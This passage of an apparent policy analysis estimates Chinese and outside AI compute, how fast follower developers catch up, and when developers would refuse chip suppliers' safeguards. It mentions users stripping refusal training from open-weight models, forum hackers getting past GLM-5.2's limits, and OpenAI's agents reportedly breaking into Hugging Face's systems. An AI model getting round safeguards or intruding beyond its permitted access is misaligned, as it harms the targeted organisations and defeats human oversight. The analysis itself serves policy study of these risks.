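If 72 per cent of the world's compute stays in the United States, US compute in the middle case would be 14 times the outside pool in 2027 and 20 times in 2030. Rhodium Group's figures are close to these, at 12 and 17 times, assuming robust enforcement and weak Chinese production. In the high case, US compute would be about 4.5 times the outside pool in 2030, close to Rhodium's figure of 5 times with strong Chinese production.

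Rhodium's optimistic case is hard to reconcile with Epoch's expectations for Nvidia. In the middle case, the United States has about 350 million H100e in 2030. China would need 70 million, almost twice its pool in the high case, to narrow the gap to fivefold. A fivefold gap therefore probably requires slower growth in the United States as well as success in China.

A global chip crisis would not be enough, because it could easily hurt China more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. An electricity shortage that mainly affected American data centres is more plausible. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) ranks China first in energy, but the G7 countries and their partners well ahead in chips and cloud services.

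### From compute to training

The pool's share of frontier training depends on what its owners do with their chips. A simple formula compares them with everyone else:

outside training ÷ other training = (outside compute ÷ other compute) × F × U.

F compares the fraction of compute that each side uses for frontier training, and U compares how efficiently each side's chips run. If both are 1, the pool's share of training equals its share of compute.

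F is probably below 1 now, since training takes less than a quarter of the compute in service in China, by ChinaTalk's figures, and about half at OpenAI. Chinese companies use a lot of compute for recommendation feeds, chatbots and cloud customers, and they can't simply switch these off. They also have less money for training. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. With so little AI revenue to lose, they could give up less by moving chips from users to training, but someone else would have to pay for the training.

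U is probably below 1 too, because Huawei's software usually gets less of a chip's rated speed than Nvidia's does.

The next table shows two possible outcomes. If the pool stays spread among many firms, F and U are both 0.5. If a few developers or the state concentrate it, F is 2 and U is 0.75.

| | Outside share of compute | Share of frontier training, if spread | Share of frontier training, if concentrated |
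|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, middle case | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| End of 2027, middle case | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| End of 2030, middle case | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| End of 2030, high case | 16% | 5% | 22% |

As a check on these results, IFP's figure of a 16-fold American lead in training compute, reported by ServerNews, would put China at 6 per cent of the two countries' total in 2026. The outside share must be lower, because Chinese firms do some of their most important training on rented chips. For the current year, the outside share is probably between the two columns and nearer the first.

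The November rule on renting could change this without adding any chips to the pool. SemiAnalysis expected Oracle's largest cluster for ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in mid-2026, or roughly 625,000 H100e. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If Chinese developers lost 500,000 H100e of rented training capacity and moved the same work home, they would need another 14 per cent of the outside pool. Training's share would rise from just under a quarter to almost 40 per cent, and users would get slower or scarcer service. Developers would probably move some of the work and cancel the rest.

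Chinese companies still have a legal way to rent. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies are allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Any training they did there would remain within reach of US-aligned suppliers.

### Can China concentrate its chips?

Frontier training comes in large, indivisible runs. If twenty firms each have 50,000 H100e, they have a million in total, but none has enough for the 5 × 10^26-operation run described earlier, which takes at least 145,000. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats the number of chips behind a single frontier model as more important than a country's total.

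Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese compute is more scattered, and even the largest sites are small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7 per cent as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

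If a Huawei 910C and its share of the network need about 1.5 kilowatts, 286 megawatts would run about 190,000 of them, or 150,000 H100e. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could just complete one run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days if Huawei devoted the whole campus to it. At 20 per cent, the run would take 200 days.

Huawei's other systems are more dispersed. Huawei has put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation, according to ServerNews, and each can hold 384 chips. If all are full, they contain about 300,000 H100e. Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster shows that a developer can join many such systems together, but they need to be close together and under one owner's control.

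The Chinese government could move AI computing onto Chinese chips, which the market has not done. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a proposed national network that would run on 80 per cent Chinese chips and could be ready in 2028. James doubts that Chinese factories can supply it in time, and a rough calculation supports that doubt. If half the $295 billion went on chips, the Chinese share would be $118 billion, enough to buy about 6 million H100e at this year's price of $19,000 each. All Chinese makers together are likely to produce only about 4.4 million from 2026 to 2028.

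Even a finished grid might not help much with frontier training. A national network needs to serve many regions and industries, whereas a frontier run needs one very large site, or a few with extremely fast links between them. The government would have to give one or two developers priority. It has the power to do this, and would have a strong reason to if it saw frontier AI as a matter of national security. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would all want to be chosen, and those left out would have to give up chips that currently earn them money.

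### How many frontier runs at once?

The answer depends on whether "frontier" means a fixed size of training run or the size of the leading developers' runs at the time. A reasonable fixed size is 5 × 10^26 operations, which needs 145,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Grunewald compared his 800,000 H100e with six simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. That comparison implies a close figure of about 133,000 H100e per run.

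The first two rows of results below show how many developers the middle-case pool could support if each did one such run while continuing its experiments and serving its users. The last two rows use a moving frontier, which starts at the upper limit for OpenAI at the end of 2026, 6 × 10^27 operations, and grows in line with the world's compute. They also assume that China uses every chip in the pool for training.

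| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pool (million H100e) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| Fixed size, 20% utilisation | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Fixed size, 40% utilisation | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| Moving frontier, 20% utilisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving frontier, 40% utilisation | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The pool could soon support several developers training at the scale of the 2025 frontier, and dozens by 2030. Matching the largest American runs would take nearly all of China's compute, but OpenAI's actual runs are probably well below the upper limit. If they are a third of that limit, a fully concentrated pool could support three or four matching runs in 2027 at 40 per cent utilisation.

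These counts assume that the pool's owners could share it freely. If each owner had only its own compute, and the largest held a quarter of the pool (about Google's share of the world's compute), that firm would have about 0.9 million H100e at the end of 2026, 1.3 million in 2027 and 4.5 million in 2030. At 20 per cent utilisation, a developer needs 1.16 million H100e to do the fixed-size run alongside its other work. The largest owner would have that many during 2027 without state help. It would still be far short of the moving frontier, where the final run alone would need about 7 million H100e at the same utilisation.

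### Huawei's sales outside China

Chinese chips could also reach developers in other countries. Wccftech's *China AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* reports a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that China's supply of AI chips could exceed its own demand by 2028, leaving a surplus to export. Jensen Huang has called the prospect an AI "Belt & Road", after China's overseas infrastructure programme. Goujon and colleagues also describe a Chinese plan to spread its full range of AI technology, from chips to applications.

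A large surplus by 2028 looks unlikely, because Huawei can't fill its existing orders. A surplus of weaker chips is more plausible, since Huawei could have more 950PRs than Chinese companies want while its best training chips remain scarce. Buyers abroad would then mostly use the exported chips to run existing models.

Chinese chip exports would spread the outside pool among more developers without enlarging it, because Huawei's chips are part of the pool wherever they are. If Chinese makers exported a tenth of their output in 2028, about 220,000 H100e would go abroad, too few for even one 5 × 10^26-operation run at 20 per cent utilisation. A tenth of the middle-case output in 2030 would be 600,000 H100e, enough for two such runs if the buyers put the chips in the right places.

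Smaller exports could put pressure on suppliers' terms sooner. A government or company that depends on Nvidia today has little choice about those terms. If Huawei could deliver even a modest cluster, that customer could threaten to leave, and an American cloud company might relax its safeguards to keep the business. The threat would be weak while Huawei has a waiting list, but more credible if Chinese production grew as fast as in the high case.

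## How far behind the frontier can an outside developer be and still defeat the safeguards?

An outside developer can be years behind the leaders and still defeat the safeguards if their purpose is to stop any outsider from ever training a dangerous model, because the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. If the safeguards only have to hold until defences are ready, the developer has to train such a model before then, which takes far more chips. In 2026, evaluators mostly found the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, which leaves defenders little time.

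### Two standards for failure

A model could be dangerous because it can, for example, guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a company's network without human help. On a strict standard, safeguards fail on the day any developer outside US-aligned chip supply has a model with such a capability and people can use it for harm. It makes no difference how much better the leading models are by then, because a pathogen made with the weaker model's help is just as deadly.

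Under a more lenient standard, safeguards can succeed just by delaying access to a dangerous capability. Leading developers reach the capability first and keep it behind safeguards. Meanwhile, software companies fix the flaws that such a model could exploit, and firms that sell synthetic DNA start screening their orders. The safeguards fail only if an outside developer's model reaches the same capability before this work is finished.

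The right standard depends on the harm. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, so a delay can prevent the damage altogether. Where no good defence exists, a delay mostly postpones the harm, and the strict standard is closer to right.

For some tools, the size of the outside pool hardly matters on either standard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do that in three days. Similar tools could help someone design a bioweapon, and no condition on chip supply would stop a determined group from training such a tool. Supply conditions can matter only for capabilities that need large general-purpose models.

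### Why a fixed capability needs less compute each year

Developers find better algorithms, so a model learns more from the same number of operations. They also improve the data by filtering out poor web pages and generating synthetic examples of the skills they want. And they use distillation, which means training new models on the outputs of stronger ones. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

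For several years, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold a year, based on a 2024 study of pre-training by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Newer estimates that include post-training are higher. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

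The ranges are so wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models from old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar ability, a method it calls quite unreliable, and found yearly falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

An outside developer may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A developer limited to small runs would miss much of that gain.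 But the experiments were tiny by current standards. Chinese developers now do runs of 10^25 operations, which should be large enough to benefit.

Outside developers may also beat the averages because they are following a leader. The leader has shown that the capability is possible, and often sells access to a model that can generate training data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures this catch-up rate separately. For each level of ability, it tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached that level by each date. That amount fell 16-fold a year under one averaging method and 60-fold under another. The post's final estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. In the comments, a critic objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for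 the benchmarks, and that the results for single levels ranged from about 2 to nearly 30,000. The critic still expected a fall of roughly 13-fold over the following year. For planning, an annual fall of 3-fold to 20-fold seems a reasonable range, with 10-fold near the middle.

The price of using a model doesn't show how much compute it took to train, because price also depends on the cost of chips, the efficiency of inference and the developer's profit margin. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that tasks costing $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out five months later. That 45-fold difference in price doesn't mean that V4-Pro took 45 times less compute to train. One study cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* used prices to estimate efficiency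 gains and, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, found a gain of only about threefold a year.

### Leaders first, then everyone else

Rising efficiency helps leading developers as well as those behind them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects, following Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's 2020 paper *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets keep advancing.

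Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has a much better model, and may have found another dangerous capability that nobody else has.

In practice, the largest developers also extend their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods secret. A performance ceiling narrows the lead. If a model already recognises handwritten digits 99 per cent of the time, more compute adds little, and weaker developers catch up.

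Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Governments can test models and build defences during what they call a critical period, before a capability spreads to irresponsible users. This argument supports safeguards on the lenient standard but counts against them on the strict one, because the access effect eventually brings every fixed capability within reach of a developer with a small pool of compute.

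### Calculating the delay

Let R be the compute that a capability needs today, and g the factor by which that requirement falls each year. After t years, the requirement is R ÷ g^t. An outside developer that can put an amount U into one run can reach the capability when the requirement has fallen to U, which gives

t = ln(R ÷ U) ÷ ln(g).

If R is five times U and g is 3, the delay is 1.46 years, or about 18 months. The table varies both inputs.

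| R ÷ U | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 50 | 43 months | 20 months | 16 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute shortfall, so a large difference in chips makes a fairly modest difference in time. At a tenfold yearly gain, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute is eight months behind one with half of it.

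The formula holds U constant, but the outside pool is growing. If a developer's compute also grows by a factor of h each year, g × h replaces g. In the middle forecast, the pool grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year through 2030, which shortens the 18-month delay to 13 months.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips an outside developer needs to reach a given capability by a given date. The next table uses a capability that took a leading developer 5 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to running 145,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

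| Time after the leader | H100s needed if g = 3 | H100s needed if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| 6 months | 84,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 year | 48,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 years | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 years | 5,400 | 150 |

Under the lenient standard, if defences take a year to build, an outside developer needs at least 15,000 to 48,000 H100s for its training run to defeat the safeguards. The strict standard has no deadline, so a few thousand chips are enough, and eventually a few hundred will be. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

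Meituan's cluster for LongCat-2.0 did about as much work as 8,300 H100s at this utilisation. It could reach the capability in the table about 31 months after the leader if g is 3, or 15 months after if g is 10. The largest single owner in the outside pool could reach that capability no more than three months after the leader if it has 0.9 million H100e and uses a quarter of them at 20 per cent utilisation. The same owner would be 14 to 30 months behind the upper limit for OpenAI's runs at the end of 2026.

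These delays apply only if compute is the sole obstacle. A follower also needs the right methods and data, and if it has to study or copy the leader's finished model first, it can't start until that model is available. If training then takes three months, the delay is at least three months, however many chips the follower has.

### What evaluators have measured

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps from 4 to 14 months.

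The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked only two months behind. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. V4-Pro scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96. On a private test of converting software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent, compared with GPT-5.5's 78.

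| Evaluator | Chinese or open model | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Five subject areas | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |

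Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. AISI had measured open models as lagging by 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

A lag in months can understate how far ahead the leaders are. The four-month lag in the last row was also a gap of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is normally about seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a jump, a follower can be level with the best model of four months ago and still need much longer to match today's. Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent difference between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, but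 that figure can't be converted into time.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models in a test of web-page coding. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

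A week later, the British and American institutes published results on a dangerous capability, cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in Chrome's code. It never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

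On the strict standard, though, the best attempt matters more than the average. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would often be harder to attack.

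### How much of the lag is due to compute?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If R is ten times U and g is 3, the formula predicts a lag of 25 months, more than three times the measured average. At g = 10 it predicts 12 months. For a tenfold gap to produce a seven-month lag, g would have to be about 50.

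Comparisons of individual models also suggest that developers catch up quickly. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5's index score in April 2026. If K2.6 took about as much compute as its predecessor K2.5, which Epoch puts at 5.8 × 10^24, Moonshot needed one-eleventh of the compute a little over eight months later, equivalent to a reduction of about 30-fold a year. Errors in either compute estimate could change this figure a great deal.

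Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, is the most likely reason that followers do so well. Epoch AI considers it alongside two other ways for a developer with little compute to keep up. Inventing better methods doesn't favour such a developer, because testing new ideas takes compute too. Copying published methods helps, but the leaders can copy them as well. Distillation mostly helps the follower, and Epoch guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

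If distillation narrows the gap threefold, the expected lag at g = 10 falls from 12 months to about 6, close to the measured average. On these assumptions, compute explains most of the remaining lag. This division between compute and distillation is approximate, because the tenfold yearly gain probably already includes some distillation.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on answers from its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, judges in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that distillation explains part of the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but far from all of it.

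Distillation also gives suppliers' safeguards some indirect influence over outside developers. A model can't learn much from answers its teacher refuses to give, and the public versions of the leading American models block a lot of work on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in that area. If distillation gives followers a threefold saving and leaders could stop it completely, followers would fall about six months further behind at g = 10.

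But followers can fill such a gap with their own training. Zhipu improved its next model, GLM-5.3, by letting it practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark of known flaws, though Epoch's broader cyber index still placed it six to seven months behind. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. So a developer that already has a good base model may be able to add a dangerous skill without another large pre-training run.

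Most of these models are weak evidence of what a developer could do with the outside pool alone, because Chinese developers have also trained on chips rented abroad. If losing those chips halved the compute available for a run, the formula would add about four months to the lag at g = 10 and eight at g = 3. The delays Chinese firms have reported since November 2026 are consistent with either figure.

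### What open weights add

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. Users need only enough chips to run the model, which is far fewer than training requires. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s.

An August 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running summary of its research, finds that models small enough for a consumer graphics card also match the frontier within a year. Attacks can be cheap too. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

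A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses all of these controls, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Users had little to undo in GLM-5.2, which CAISI found helped to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get past its remaining limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

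Open weights therefore make the strict standard much easier to fail. It fails if one outside developer has enough chips for a single training run and publishes a dangerous model, even if all other outsiders own almost no chips. Suppliers could forbid only their own customers from publishing such a model.

Some Chinese developers do delay or withhold their models' weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety testing with selected security firms. Alibaba has moved towards keeping its best models closed.

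### Is a delay of months worth anything?

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar. In April 2026, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had measured. If outside developers take six months to match them, software companies have that long to search their own code for vulnerabilities with a better tool than most attackers have.

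Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems could fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

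Finding a flaw early doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Browsers update themselves, so the delay between a fix and its installation is fairly short. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years, and a head start of four to eight months will not be enough for many of them.

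The problem is probably worse in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very good protein model may not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with the help of a somewhat weaker one. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help whichever model an attacker used, but it requires new rules in many countries. If that takes two years and g is 10, an outside developer could match today's worked example with about 1,500 H100s before the rules were in place, and Meituan's cluster is already several times that size.

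## How large must the outside pool be before a developer refuses a supplier's conditions?

A developer that could train a dangerous model on outside compute may still agree to a supplier's safeguards, because agreeing gets it more chips. It refuses once outside compute exceeds a certain share of all the compute it could have, and that share is lower when the safeguards are more burdensome. If they are as burdensome as losing a tenth of its compute, the developer refuses only if outside chips supply more than about 90 per cent of the total. If they are as burdensome as losing six-sevenths, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. The share for the best-supplied developer matters more than the national average, because one capable developer that refuses can be enough to defeat the safeguards.

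### A simple model of the bargain

The model below is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real developers. Suppose a developer has an amount U of outside compute, and a supplier offers it a further amount C if it adopts safeguards. The safeguards impose a burden k in lost revenue, delays and staff time. Assume compute is worth a × ln(compute) to the developer, where a is a constant. Every doubling is then worth the same, about 0.69a, whether the developer goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. Similarly, in the earlier formula for delay, each doubling of compute brings a given capability forward by the same number of months.

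If the developer refuses, it has a × ln(U). If it accepts, it has a × ln(U + C) − k. It therefore accepts when

a × ln(U + C) − k ≥ a × ln(U),

which rearranges to

a × ln((U + C) ÷ U) ≥ k.

Dividing by a, taking exponentials and inverting both sides gives

U ÷ (U + C) ≤ e^(−k/a).

The left side is the outside share of the developer's potential compute, and the right side is the critical share. Only k/a, the cost of the safeguards relative to the value of compute, matters.

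That ratio is easier to judge as a loss of compute. Suppose the safeguards use a fraction x of all the developer's compute, perhaps because a second model checks every request. A developer that accepts them has (1 − x) × (U + C) left, so the critical share is 1 − x. A delay can also be converted to a loss of compute. If safety testing delays each model by d years, the critical share is g^(−d), where g is again the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

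| k/a | Equivalent loss of compute | Equivalent delay if g = 10 | Equivalent delay if g = 3 | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2 weeks | 1 month | 90% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 10 months | 22 months | 14% |

The more a safeguard burdens a developer, therefore, the smaller the outside pool needs to be before the developer refuses it. A filter for dangerous biology questions probably belongs near the top of the table. A ban on publishing a model's weights could be much further down for a company such as Zhipu, which has built its following partly by letting anyone download its models.

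The share that matters in this model is the share of a developer's compute that comes from the outside pool, not the pool's share of the world's compute, which is about 7 per cent at the end of 2026. Chinese firms have about 4.6 million H100e, of which 3.5 million, or 76 per cent, is outside. If they bargained as a single developer and suppliers offered only the 1.1 million they now rent, they would accept safeguards only if the burden was smaller than that of losing 24 per cent of their compute. To get more burdensome safeguards accepted, suppliers would have to offer more compute.

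### What the economics of coercion adds

Economists and political scientists have studied similar bargains between countries. Albert Hirschman founded the field in 1945 with *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. His central point was that both sides can benefit from trade while one needs it much more than the other (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, 2026). In the model above, a developer depends on its supplier in this sense when C is large compared with U.

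Much of this leverage comes from a few hubs in the world economy. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and how a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgium-based messaging service that about 11,000 financial institutions used by 2016. The oil market, by contrast, has too many sellers for anyone to control it this way. ASML's EUV machines are an even tighter chokepoint than SWIFT, while the AI chip market is becoming slightly more like the oil market as Huawei's output grows.

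Farrell and Newman also argue that states stay in a network only as long as the benefits exceed the costs, which is the same test the developer applies. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, call this test the participation constraint and derive what a country loses when another cuts off its supplies:

β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to inputs the other country controls, β describes how output rises with inputs, and σ measures how easily the target can switch between inputs. Replacing Ω with C ÷ (U + C) turns the logarithm into ln((U + C) ÷ U). The formula then matches the developer's gain from accepting, with a equal to β ÷ (σ − 1). The match is only in form, because the original formula uses shares of spending and its logarithm comes from imperfect substitution between inputs.

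Even so, σ accounts for how easily an input can be replaced, which the simple model does not. A later paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), sets β at 0.8 and σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for other goods and services. This makes a about 1.03 for financial services and 0.16 for the rest. If safeguards cost k = 0.1, the critical share is 91 per cent for an input as hard to replace as finance, but only 54 per cent for one as easy to replace as ordinary goods. Neither value of σ was estimated for chips, but the comparison suggests that better Huawei software would make developers more willing to refuse, even if Huawei's chip output did not grow.

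### How much leverage a small alternative removes

In their 2026 paper, Clayton and colleagues also find that a coercing country's power rises disproportionately as its market share approaches 100 per cent. Power here means the most that a target would give up to avoid losing its supplies. They describe the difference between controlling 95 and 85 per cent of an input as large, because the extra 10 per cent outside the coercer's control gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. They also expect an "enormous loss of power" if the US-led coalition's share of finance falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

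Their calculation centres on ln(1 ÷ (1 − share controlled)), which also gives the highest k/a that a developer would accept in the bargaining model.

| Share the supplier controls | Outside share | Highest k/a accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 85% | 15% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.7 |

These numbers support the claim but make it less dramatic. The supplier's power falls by 37 per cent as its control drops from 95 to 85 per cent, and by 30 per cent between 90 and 80. The steepest loss comes earlier, when an alternative grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market and the supplier's power halves. In their article for the IMF, Clayton and colleagues go further, saying that at 85 per cent the coercer's leverage "dissipates rapidly". That would be too strong for chips, because a developer that gets 15 per cent of its potential compute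 from outside would still accept safeguards as burdensome as losing 85 per cent of its compute.

Russia is a real but poorly measured example. After invading Crimea in 2014, it built its own bank messaging system and reduced its reliance on Western finance. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the US-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, and that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. The fall in share alone reduces the logarithm by only 31 per cent. Much of the rest came from Russia spending less on foreign financial services overall. The estimated fall in the coalition's share varies between versions of the trade data, and in one the share is nearly stable, so Clayton and colleagues treat the evidence as inconclusive.

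### Developers with nothing to lose

The bargain works only if the supplier has something to offer. If US rules deny a developer chips altogether, C is zero, and the developer has no reason to accept safeguards, however light.

A very small offer is almost as weak. The November rule lets a data centre provide about 750 H100s without a licence. These would add at most 1.5 per cent to the compute of a developer with 50,000 H100e of its own, so the developer would refuse any safeguards that reduced its compute by more than 1.5 per cent.

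### When a government forbids compliance

A developer may want to accept a supplier's conditions but fear its own government. If Beijing punished companies for accepting American conditions, k could become so large that the critical share fell almost to zero. This is a realistic possibility, because Beijing has already discouraged firms from buying Nvidia chips that Washington would let them buy.

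Public opinion could raise the cost of accepting a supplier's conditions even without a formal ban. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a country threatened by a trading partner and assumes the country gains politically from resisting when people share a norm against giving in. Under a similar norm, a Chinese company that let an American supplier inspect its models could lose customers or state contracts.

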